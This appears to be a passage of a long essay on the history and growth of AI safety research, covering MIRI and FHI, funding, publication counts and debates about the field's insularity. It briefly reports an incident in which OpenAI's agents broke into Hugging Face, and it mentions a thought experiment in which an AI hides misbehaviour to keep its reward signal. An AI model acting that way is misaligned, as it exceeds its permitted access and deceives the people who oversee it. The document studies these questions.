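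In the meantime, MIRI had largely stopped publishing. MIRI (2018) explained that it would keep most new results private by default. Its staff had already told Karnofsky in 2011 that publishing could be dangerous. The new research aimed at "deconfusion", or learning to think about AI without getting confused. MIRI (2019) applied the policy to its research overall, with exceptions. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who joined in 2018, kept his work open, and the institute still published a long series on agents that are part of the world they reason about.

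Secrecy made MIRI harder to judge, and perhaps harder to fund. Its year-end fundraiser raised $952,000 in 2018 and $601,000 in 2019. MIRI named its secrecy policy as one possible reason for the fall, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in how donors timed their gifts for tax purposes. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI weeks later, so at least one big funder was willing to fund research the public couldn't read.

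In December 2020 MIRI reported slower progress than expected on the private research directions it had begun in 2017, and it cut back over the next two years. Its spending peaked in 2020, when its team was largest, and reached its lowest point in 2022.

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded MIRI to hasten smarter-than-human AI, but by 2024 it was trying to prevent it. When its newsletter returned in April 2024 after a break of almost two years, MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change". It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

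By the end of 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven and a separate governance team, which worked on how governments could enforce such a halt and drafted an international agreement. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the New York Times non-fiction list. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. A small amount of technical alignment research continued.

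MIRI (2025) set a $6 million target for its first fundraiser in six years and said it did not know how many past funders would support its new direction. It later reported raising $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or 57% of the target in total. It was not in immediate danger, because it had expected to have $10 million in reserve even if it raised nothing.

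MIRI's median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, of which $3.2 million was for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Because of the change, most of the "research" is the governance team's work. Using that figure to compare MIRI's technical research with that of 2014 would therefore suggest growth, when there has probably been a decline.

### Pay, publication and independence

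Pay has risen far faster than prices. The Singularity Institute's four main staff earned between $36,000 and $80,000 in early 2011. In 2026 METR, also a charity, was offering up to $503,000, according to 金融界. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) reported a range of $402,048 to $578,583 in a later METR advertisement for an investigator of cyber incidents. A charity that wants people with experience of the most advanced models has to recruit from the same small group as AI companies do.

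Universities could not compete in the same way. Even when FHI had millions of pounds to spend, its new staff had to fit into Oxford's pay structure. FHI also found it almost impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Companies can also keep staff by means other than salaries. Fortune reported that Google DeepMind was barring some AI researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months after they left. If such restrictions apply to safety researchers too, they slow the spread of their knowledge.

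An institute's source of money seems to have affected its publishing at least as much as its host did. FHI was always part of a university, but the pressure to write conventional academic papers eased as unrestricted gifts replaced project grants. MIRI, a charity with loyal donors, was free to publish almost nothing for years, which a university department or a company selling products might not have tolerated. As a result, outsiders had little new work from MIRI to assess.

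Independence from the AI companies is hardest for the groups that study the companies' own models. METR works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because it can't test an unreleased model without its developer's help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR investigated alongside Redwood. Ottenheimer, a security specialist who is openly hostile to METR, lists the conditions under which it worked:

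- METR's staff did the work on OpenAI's premises, with data that OpenAI had assembled.
- They analysed it partly with an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI had donated.
- OpenAI could remove passages from the report, and METR accepted some of its suggestions on emphasis and tone.
- On the first two visits METR saw only 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and it received the full set on the third.

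METR disclosed most of these details in its own report. They don't prove that it softened its findings, but they mean that a reader has to trust OpenAI's choice of evidence as well as METR's judgement. MIRI avoids this problem because it doesn't need access to anyone's models. That leaves it free to call for the whole industry to stop, but it can say less about what a particular system does.

Government institutes can fund their own research, but politicians decide the institutes' purpose. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

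## Publication counts before and after 2015

In 2014 researchers wrote roughly 30 to 50 papers on AI safety in the narrow sense. In 2026 two machine learning conferences alone accepted almost 1,000. But people have counted the field's papers in very different ways, and under a broad enough definition there were already thousands a year before 2020.

### How many papers there were before 2015

The best starting point is the list that MIRI keeps of its own publications. It contains these numbers of articles and reports, leaving out books:

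| Year | Items |
|---|---|
| 2001–09 | 10 |
| 2010 | 10 |
| 2011 | 3 |
| 2012 | 8 |
| 2013 | 22 |
| 2014 | 17 |
| 2015 | 14 |
| 2016 | 12 |
| 2017 | 7 |
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 3 |

The jump in 2013 fits MIRI's turn from movement-building to research, but it also reflects a broad definition of "publication". Sixteen of the 22 items for that year are self-published technical reports, working papers, drafts or brief notes. Two of the papers for 2014 have the same six authors and deal with the same problem. Another is about selecting embryos for intelligence and has little to do with AI.

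Counting only peer-reviewed work gives a much smaller number. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a 2012 LessWrong post, lists five peer-reviewed publications by MIRI's fellows and associates from 2000 to 2011, while MIRI's own list has 23 items for those years. The post predicted eight more for 2012. Publishers delayed four of them, but four others came out, so MIRI published more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in the previous twelve years combined.

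The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published far more, mostly on other subjects. It lists four books up to 2014, on global catastrophic risks, human enhancement, nanotechnology and superintelligence. Only the book on superintelligence is mainly about AI. FHI's *Archived Papers* is similarly mixed, and includes a 2013 paper by Armstrong on the risks of oracle AI, one on drones and another on global poverty. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the amount of AI safety research from the 40 journal papers that FHI counted in its first two years. By 2012 it was producing perhaps a handful of relevant papers a year, some jointly with MIRI.

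In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed everything they could find on how to deal with the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their reference list has 313 entries, but many support only passing points. These include a law on US defence spending, a study of how the media affect men's body image, and a science-fiction story by Isaac Asimov.

Of the first 47 references in alphabetical order, at most a dozen discuss the dangers of advanced AI or when it might arrive. At that rate, the whole list would include about 80 such works. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who come later in the alphabet, have eight entries each. Even 100 works would be a small literature for a list that goes back to the 1990s and includes blog posts.

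There were very roughly 15 to 20 papers in 2012 and 30 to 50 a year in 2013 and 2014, counting MIRI's list, FHI's relevant papers, and those of independent authors such as Hibbard and Ben Goertzel. Most earlier years probably had fewer than 20.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science that groups papers by which other papers they cite. One group contained 1,268 papers on the future of AI, including its risks. From a sample, they estimated that 41% of these papers, or about 520, were relevant to AI safety.

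They found that the group had grown steadily since 2010. If all the relevant papers appeared between 2010 and 2020, and the yearly number rose by the same amount each year from zero in 2009, the eleven yearly counts would be in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11, which add up to 66. The share for 2014 would be 5/66, or about 39 papers. The real growth was surely less regular, but this figure falls in the middle of the range estimated from the institutes' lists.

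### What the early papers were like

Most early papers were philosophy, forecasting or economics. MIRI's ten titles for 2010 include "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence" and "Economic Implications of Software Minds". Only one, Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory", is plainly about logic or decision theory. About half the titles were plainly about those subjects in 2013, and slightly more than half in 2014. No title from 2013 or 2014 mentions machine learning or neural networks.

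A 2014 paper on the prisoner's dilemma is typical of the mathematical work. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The six authors considered players that are computer programs and can read each other's code. Such a program can follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that my opponent will cooperate". A theorem of mathematical logic due to Martin Löb implies that two programs with this rule both find the proof and cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. The result, which needed no data or experiments, might matter for advanced AI systems that inspect one another.

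Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals in this literature into measures for society, such as regulating or banning research, and ways of designing or confining an AI. Many of the proposals were thought experiments. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, for example, suggested giving an AI goals that are easy to satisfy. If it got nearly the maximum reward just for receiving a signal from its operators, it would have little to gain from attacking them. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that it would have a reason to hide any misbehaviour that might make them cut the signal.

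AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring considered offering an AI everything it could ever want if it turned itself into a harmless simpleton. They thought AIs of many designs would accept the offer. Nobody could test such ideas in 2012 because no suitable machine existed.

None of the institute's five peer-reviewed publications up to 2011 appeared at a leading machine learning conference. Three were book chapters, two of them in a volume that Bostrom had co-edited, and the other two were in the proceedings of a small conference on AGI.

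MIRI announced in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013) that it was publishing Sotala and Yampolskiy's 60-page survey itself because no journal would take something so long. The survey later appeared in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*, after the mathematician Olle Häggström organised an event that led to its publication. A search limited to computer science journals would miss it.

### Searching by keyword and citation

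In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic made an early attempt to measure the whole field. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, including explainability, fairness, privacy and value alignment. They adjusted their search terms in Scopus until about 90% of sampled results seemed relevant. They found a significant increase in research since 2015.

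Their tables suggest that little of this was AI safety in the narrow sense. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers than any other journal (249). Common keywords included forecasting (1,289 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738).

The search terms help explain this. One query matched any record that contained "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence". A paper that predicts a company's sales with readable rules, and calls them interpretable, could match. Such a paper may well be relevant to their broad topic, so the 90% figure can be correct even if most of the results are unrelated to catastrophe. Interpretability was also the largest source of growth in their data.

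Work on existential risk was counted under "AI ethics", because that query included "friendly AI" and "superintelligence" with "risk". The query also included "machine ethics", so work on existential risk can't be separated from work on machine ethics. AI ethics had been growing since 2003 and grew much faster from 2010, while papers on AI policy hardly existed before 2018. The year 2015 is therefore a clearer turning point for some topics than for others.

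Toner and Acharya avoided some of the problems of keywords. They used them only to find 42 promising groups of papers on their citation map, then read titles and abstracts and kept the eight groups that seemed most relevant. These contained 15,197 papers:

- 6,154 on robustness, or keeping AI systems reliable under attack and in unfamiliar conditions
- 5,004 on interpretability, or understanding how AI systems work inside
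- 4,039 on reward learning, in which a machine works out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback

The robustness groups contained almost no papers before 2014. Most of that research is about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool a program, such as a picture of a school bus changed so that the program labels it an ostrich. Researchers first described these in 2014 and 2015, and the number of papers began rising rapidly around 2017. Reward learning grew more gradually and already had a substantial literature before 2015, much of it about teaching robots by demonstration.

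Toner and Acharya acknowledged how much they relied on their own judgment. They thought many reward-learning papers aimed to make robots more responsive to their users and had little to do with safety. Their estimates of relevance also vary within the report, with one group of reward-learning papers listed as 81% relevant in one table and 56% in another.

By the higher figures, the eight groups contain about 12,700 relevant papers, about 24 times as many as the group on the future of AI. By 2021, most research that might make AI safer came from people who were not writing about AI risk itself.

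The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which belongs to the same centre at Georgetown University, has since produced much higher counts. It trained a machine learning model to recognise articles on AI safety and ran the model on a database of hundreds of millions of publications. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. The yearly number rose by 312% over the period and grew especially sharply in 2023.

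ETO deliberately used a very broad definition and warns that its model sometimes selects irrelevant articles. Algorithmic fairness and gender bias were among the prominent topics in an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*.

That edition reported about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022. If growth was even in both editions, the later one contains about 13% more articles for the years both cover. Some of the apparent growth between the two totals therefore comes from changes in the data or the model.

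### Counting by motive

A bibliography compiled in 2020 comes closest to the narrow sense. Its two compilers wanted to help donors judge organisations that work on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world profoundly. They included only papers motivated by concern about such AI, and excluded any that someone would probably have written anyway.

The compilers tried to find everything that 17 safety organisations, including MIRI, FHI, OpenAI and DeepMind, produced in traditional academic formats between 2016 and 2020. They found about 360 items, or 72 a year. They also added about 570 other items, such as blog posts, older papers and work from elsewhere, without trying to be complete.

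Motives are hard to judge from outside. One machine learning researcher complained that the bibliography included a paper by Dan Hendrycks with co-authors at DeepMind but left out another of his papers from the same year, which had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list. The researcher suspected that the compilers were judging motives by the name of the organisation, which would be unfair to doctoral students at ordinary universities.

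He also asked them to imagine that a small group at MIRI had been working on methods for verifying neural networks and getting little attention. He was fairly sure the bibliography would have included the group's papers, yet it left out an early paper by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that had helped turn the subject into an active academic field.

One of the compilers partly agreed, and said that MIRI's papers would probably explain the connection to advanced AI, which makes the motive easier for a non-expert to recognise. The compiler proposed treating such cases consistently by leaving out more of DeepMind's work rather than adding more from universities. The researcher was happier with that, but still thought results mattered more than motives.

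Any count in the narrow sense is likely to favour organisations that say they work on safety over people who do similar work without saying so.

### Safety papers at the leading conferences

A project published in 2026 used a language model to classify 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, by reading their abstracts instead of searching for keywords. Each paper was put in one class. The safety class covered only work on the most advanced AI and on systems that pursue the wrong goals, while fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of ordinary systems had separate classes.

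Silva (2026) did something similar in *Whose Safety?* for 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A dash marks a year without a separate figure.

| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share | Safety papers, ten conferences (Silva) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | – | – |
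| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The figures for 2026 cover only ICLR and ICML, so the final number will be higher. The three conferences accepted 2,701 papers in 2019, and ICLR and ICML alone accepted 11,979 in 2026. The number of safety papers grew 111-fold because the total number of papers grew 4.4-fold and safety's share of them grew 25-fold.

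The two counts agree closely, but they are not fully independent. Silva's ten conferences include the other project's three, and the two projects used similar definitions of safety. Both projects also used DeepSeek models, so a mistake those models tend to make could appear in both counts.

Silva tested for this by giving samples to a model from a different family, Google's Gemma. Gemma and the main model agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. They agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was a central aim of the paper or only a side note, with raw agreement of 85% and a Cohen's κ of 0.46. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A person reviewed 131 disagreements across all the labels and judged the main model right in 96 of them.

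These errors are too small to explain a rise from 0.5% to 6.4%. They matter more for the exact level in any one year, especially the early years, when a few wrong labels could noticeably change the total.

Silva's purpose was to criticise the accepted definition of "safety". Silva argues that it determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Only 11% of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities.

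Part of the result follows from Silva's own rules, which generally put work on social bias in the ethics class. Silva acknowledges this and relies on other measures, such as the words authors use for racial harm. This is a good reason not to treat the narrow definition as the natural one, whether or not the wider argument is right.

### One year counted six ways

The year 2019 shows how much the method matters, because most of these counts cover it:

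| What someone counted | Papers for 2019 |
|---|---|
| Items on MIRI's own list | 3 |
| Safety papers at three leading conferences | 9 |
| Technical papers from 17 safety organisations | 73 |
| Technical papers in the bibliography from any organisation | 92 |
| The same, with blog posts | 125 |
| Articles that ETO's model recognised | about 4,400 |

ETO's figure is an estimate. A 312% rise in five years means the annual total became 4.12 times as large, growing about 33% a year if growth was even. At that rate, a six-year total of 45,000 implies about 3,300 articles in 2018 and 4,400 in 2019. The earlier edition implies about 3,900.

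ETO's count, the largest, is almost 500 times the conference count. Some of the difference arises because ETO covered all of science, while the conference project covered three meetings. The bibliography is a fairer comparison because it also had no limit on where a paper appeared, but ETO's count is still 48 times the bibliography's 92 technical papers. The bibliography's compilers surely missed some work from outside the safety organisations, but they would have had to miss thousands of papers to explain the difference.

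Silva's data show how much the definition of AI safety alone changes the count, because the set of papers stays the same. Of the 6,946 papers from 2020, 34 were on safety and 318 on ethics. Counting both as AI safety gives 352, about ten times as many as safety alone, and adding work on reliability would raise the count further.

Comparing counts carelessly can therefore greatly distort the growth rate. Going from about 40 papers in 2014 to ETO's 4,400 in 2019 would be a 110-fold increase, while going from 40 to the bibliography's 92 technical papers for 2019 is an increase of 130%. The second comparison is much better, but it probably understates growth in the narrow sense a little, because the 40 includes papers on policy and forecasting and the 92 does not.

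### What holds under every definition

The number of AI safety papers rose after 2015 in every count that covers the whole field. But almost every part of AI was growing, so safety papers would have increased severalfold even if they had only kept pace. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the yearly number of papers at five leading AI conferences went from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, though this somewhat exaggerates the rise because one of the five did not meet in 2014. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that publication sped up after 2015 in all five of the subfields it examined.

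Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole under some definitions but not others. Its share rose from well under 1% to more than 6% in the conference counts, but was about 2% in both editions of ETO's broad count. Research on fairness, robustness and explanation was already large before 2020, so including it raises the starting point and makes the later growth less steep.

Safety is also a small part of AI research in every later count. The highest figure is 8.3%, for 2026. Toner and Acharya's eight groups made up less than 1% of 1.9 million AI papers.

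The timing is also fairly consistent across the sources. In the conference data, the fastest growth came well after 2015. Safety papers at the three conferences increased by about 83% a year from 2019 to 2023 and then by about 115% a year to 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS. ETO's count also had an unusually large jump in 2023. In the narrow sense, the years just after 2015 brought new organisations and much more money, but most of the papers came later.

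The bibliography shows that technical papers from the safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. The compilers could not explain the fall. The pandemic may have played a part, although papers on policy and forecasting did not fall. Organisations may also not yet have reported their most recent work. The technical total including blog posts and outside work rose from 125 to 161 over the same period.

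### Who writes the papers

Before 2015, a large share of the narrow literature came from MIRI and FHI. The conference project found that dedicated organisations now account for a much smaller share. It checked each safety paper's author affiliations and acknowledgements against a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of nine papers had a match. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the project could obtain had one, or 16%.

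The safety organisations and their funders had not withdrawn, since their papers increased 30-fold. But papers without a link went from 4 to 804.

The starting share is based on only nine papers, so a single mistake would change it by 11 percentage points. The later share is a lower bound, because the project could find only organisations on its list and could miss an acknowledgement deep in an appendix. If newer organisations were more likely to be missed, the true fall was smaller.

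The 2020 bibliography gives some independent support for the same trend. Safety organisations produced 79% of its technical papers for 2019 and 61% of those for 2020, though these shares are probably too high because the compilers searched much harder for the organisations' work than for anyone else's.

Across all years, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link. The training programme MATS led 48 of them, and Google DeepMind led 42. DeepMind staff appeared on 107 papers in all, because company researchers often advise projects that others lead. Among funders, Open Philanthropy was thanked in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and FLI in 8.

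Researchers outside the dedicated organisations may not be doing the same kind of work as those inside them. The model classified papers by their titles and abstracts, so researchers could enter the count by describing their existing work as "alignment" without changing much else. Open Philanthropy had the same worry about grant applicants in 2017. The growth outside the dedicated organisations shows that researchers there are publishing more work under the name of safety, but it is weaker evidence about their motives.

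### What the counts miss

Much of the field's writing never reaches a journal or conference. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several of Yudkowsky's blog posts alongside academic papers, and Juric and colleagues complained that good ideas were scattered across blogs and their comments, where other researchers could easily overlook them and have to reinvent them. Including posts in publication counts creates another problem, because one post may contain a theorem and another a few paragraphs of opinion.

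Conference counts also leave out reports and preprints that nobody submits. They would not include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 preprint by Amodei and others that translated worries about advanced AI into problems that machine learning researchers could work on. It was the second most cited work in Toner and Acharya's group on the future of AI.

Publication counts miss research that is kept private. MIRI's list has 22 items for 2013, 3 for 2019, and none for 2022 or 2023. The institute had far more money in 2019 than in 2013, but it had decided not to publish most of its results. Companies have their own reasons not to publish, and bibliographies can't show how much safety research they withhold.

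These gaps may be largest for the research closest to the original worry. Silva found 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety papers, on biological risks, tests for dangerous abilities, AI systems that scheme against their users, and methods for controlling AI that may be untrustworthy. Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and training them to follow people's wishes made up 72%. Much of the work on scheming and control may be in company reports and on blogs, so the small number of conference papers doesn't prove that few people study it.

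None of the counts measures quality. The paper on logical induction that helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give millions of dollars appears twice on MIRI's list, in full and abridged versions, while a brief technical note appears once.

Citation counts are not a much better guide. ETO found that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI as a whole, but a paper can be cited because it is useful, famous or wrong. In Toner and Acharya's group of publications on the future of AI, the most cited work by far was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book that many AI researchers are sceptical of.

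## Histories and testimony on what caused the growth

Histories and interviews offer three explanations for the growth of AI safety research. MIRI and FHI may have supplied the ideas, people and contacts. Large donors may have created the field from 2015 onwards. Or progress in machine learning may have been enough to produce it anyway. These explanations are compatible, and each accounts for some of the growth better than the others do. The institutes and their donors best explain who entered first and what they worked on, while progress in AI probably explains much of how large the field later became.

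Most of the evidence comes from people who took part. They can say whom they met, in what order things happened and why they made a decision, but they are much less reliable on what would have happened without them. They have also read the same books and talked to one another for years, so their accounts may not be independent even when they agree. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study of researchers' views, tried to reduce this problem by asking people to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others.

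### Ideas, people and contacts

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its staff looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress on it was possible, attracted people to it and then let others take over. When AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences, which Sandberg thinks helped make the subject credible. But he concedes that on many topics FHI's associates elsewhere did the "lion's share" of the field-building, while FHI gave them a stable place to visit.

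MIRI's main goal from early 2013 was to help create a research field. In its review of 2014, MIRI called this a team effort, in which it worked on technical problems while FHI, CSER and FLI did more to reach the public, policymakers and funders. Publicity about AI risk increased greatly in 2014, and the website Edge.org, which asks well-known thinkers one question a year, chose advanced AI as its subject for 2015. MIRI gave others most of the credit for the publicity, which is believable because it had donors to impress and therefore a reason to claim the credit itself.

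The basic worry is much older than either institute. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines were bringing the catastrophe of machine dominance "nearer and nearer". Nobody built a research field on this warning for forty years. Perhaps developing the idea required an institution, or perhaps the machines of the time were too weak for anyone to care.

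Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into AI safety. Stuart Russell and others then took the ideas to machine learning researchers, although most academics long regarded the field as "very fringe".

Ough counts dozens of former FHI staff in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. According to Ough, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at FHI before they helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train every major language model. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars produced a test of truthfulness that leading developers still use.

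A few people could have a large influence at first, because DeepMind and OpenAI together had at most five or six full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. By 2025 the field had roughly 600 technical staff, and most of them must have arrived by some other route. A job at FHI also doesn't prove that FHI changed someone's mind, because before 2015 a person who already worried about advanced AI had almost nowhere else to work on it.

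The link from the institutes' ideas to ordinary machine learning runs partly through "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 preprint by Dario Amodei and others. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky to this preprint, which set out five research problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- stopping a system from gaming its reward
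- supervising a system when people can't check everything it does
- letting it explore without doing damage
- keeping it reliable when conditions change

Amodei knew the institutes' arguments well, since he had debated them with Tallinn in 2011. But he had rejected some of their central concepts, and his five problems look little like MIRI's mathematics. He seems to have got his question from the institutes, but he found his own way to study it.

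### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom's book became a New York Times bestseller. Ough writes that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and that Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had read about AI risk. The following year Bostrom spoke to a United Nations committee about dangerous future technologies. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund still recommended the book to anyone who wanted to understand the fund's concerns about AI.

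The book may not have prompted Musk's $10 million donation, which followed within months. Musk's stated reason was the concern of leading AI researchers, and FLI, which distributed the money, had launched before the book came out. However, FLI's founders had ties to Bostrom. Max Tegmark had written a paper with him in 2005, and Tallinn was a visitor to FHI. Without the book, the same people would still have known one another and shared many of the same worries, though they might have found it harder to persuade others.

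The patience of FHI's first funders also contributed to the book's success. Bostrom had directed the institute for nine years by then, and James Martin could hardly have foreseen in 2005 that his gift would help produce a bestseller about AI.

Seth Baum of GCRI told Ough that AI now seemed to be heading towards many separate systems, whereas the paperclip story in Bostrom's influential book is about a single system that breaks out and takes over. He thought it a little harsh to call this a mistake, since Bostrom was writing before meaningful AI existed. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, thought a good part of FHI's research was poor and maybe even harmful, because it treated risks such as AI and pandemics separately when the same institutions and incentives produce many of them.

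### What the money did

Spending on the field nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, and donors paid for jobs that would not otherwise have existed. It is harder to tell how much interest they created. In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Funders can evidently buy research time from people who don't share their convictions, but the money bought very little if those people would have done similar research anyway.

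The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a rough test of how much the money mattered. The Future Fund closed, but the three leading machine learning conferences had more than seven times as many safety papers in 2024 as in 2022. Ahmed had wondered whether the whole community might dissolve, but found the opposite had happened.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of losing FTX's money, because Open Philanthropy and other funders kept giving, earlier grants had already funded the training of many researchers, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed. Still, the field evidently kept growing after losing a very large donor. By 2026 only about 16% of the safety papers at these conferences had a traceable link to a safety organisation or funder, so donors can't have paid directly for most of them, even allowing for missed links.

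FHI also used the greenhouse method for whole brain emulation, with an early workshop and roadmap and some of the same people as in AI safety. Research on brain emulation has grown steadily, but Sandberg says it has remained small and somewhat specialised. An able institute and an early start were therefore not enough to produce a large field. AI safety later received far more money, and the technology its researchers worried about began to arrive. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

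Open Philanthropy has also published histories of other young fields that philanthropists supported, including bioethics and geriatrics. They show what a funder can do, such as pay for training and conferences. They can't settle what caused AI safety to grow, because neither of those fields had a technology advancing as fast as machine learning did after 2012.

### Progress in machine learning

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) attributes the field to both old worries about a technological singularity and the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. At that time, AI safety still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger ones.

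Sandberg, FHI's own historian, attributes much of the growth to progress in AI, though he had every reason to credit FHI instead. He writes that the advances of the 2010s surprised even specialists, and that questions about governing AI became more pressing once deep learning had taken off. Similarly, the arguments for worrying had been available to Bart Selman's colleagues for years, but he says they changed their minds because machines were starting to see and hear.

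The timing fits this explanation best in the later years:

| Period | What grew | What came shortly before or during it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Publicity about AI risk | *Superintelligence*, and Google's purchase of DeepMind |
| 2015–16 | Spending, from $1.75 million in 2014 to $6.56 million in 2016 | The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift |
| 2023–24 | Safety papers at three conferences, from 48 in 2022 to 370 in 2024 | The release of ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX |
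| 2025–26 | Giving by 13 funders, from $566 million to an expected $1,852 million | A rise in the value of AI companies |

If progress in AI alone could produce the field, researchers with no ties to MIRI or FHI should also have taken up safety. They did, if safety is defined broadly enough to include research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a program. People who weren't writing about AI risk did most of that research.

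The explanation is weaker for the narrow sense. Engineers have a reason to fix a program that mistakes a bus for an ostrich, but such an error doesn't lead them to think about human extinction. Companies with similar technology also differ greatly in how many people they assign to safety. By Olson's rough count, OpenAI had about 200 safety staff in 2026 and xAI had two or three. xAI's founder, Musk, had praised Bostrom's book and paid for the first grants competition, so contact with the institutes' ideas doesn't reliably produce safety research either.

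### The charge of insularity

Some scholars accept that the institutes and donors had great influence but object to how they used it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

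They begin with an imaginary computer science student who cares about ethics. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career in AI because of its discussions, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's forums. Each step is sensible, but the same community supplied the problem, the reading list and the career advice, and it may also supply grants to work on the problem and forecasts that make it seem urgent. When many people in the community agree that AI could be catastrophic, an outsider can't easily tell how many reached that view independently. Some of them then take jobs in companies and policy organisations, where their views can shape decisions that affect everyone.

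Other work supports parts of this account. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues' study for the claims that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy. *Mind the Gap!* reports a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, which found that safety researchers and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborated within their own groups, with only fragile connections between the two.

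Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that donors had deliberately built a funnel to draw scientists and policy specialists into one ideology. He said that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously, were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. He worried that this was crowding out other views. *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in *Science*, had already pointed out that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

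Ozy Brennan answers a similar complaint in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, arguing that all social movements raise money, court influential people and advise their members on how to talk to journalists, so none of this is evidence of a conspiracy. That is true, but Ahmed and colleagues worry that a close community may test its beliefs badly, which it could do without a conspiracy and with the best intentions.

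Parts of the community have paid for criticism. In 2022 the Future Fund published its estimates of the risk from AI and offered prizes for arguments that would change them substantially. Karnofsky's long critique of the Singularity Institute also appeared on a forum used by the institute's own supporters. These examples show that members could disagree openly, though the Future Fund chose which questions to offer prizes for. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a code of practice that would require researchers to share their materials and document their tests so that outsiders could check their claims.

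The criticism probably describes the early field better than the present one, because most safety papers at the main conferences now come from people with no traceable link to its organisations. Influence over policy may still be much more concentrated than authorship.

### The charge of ideological roots

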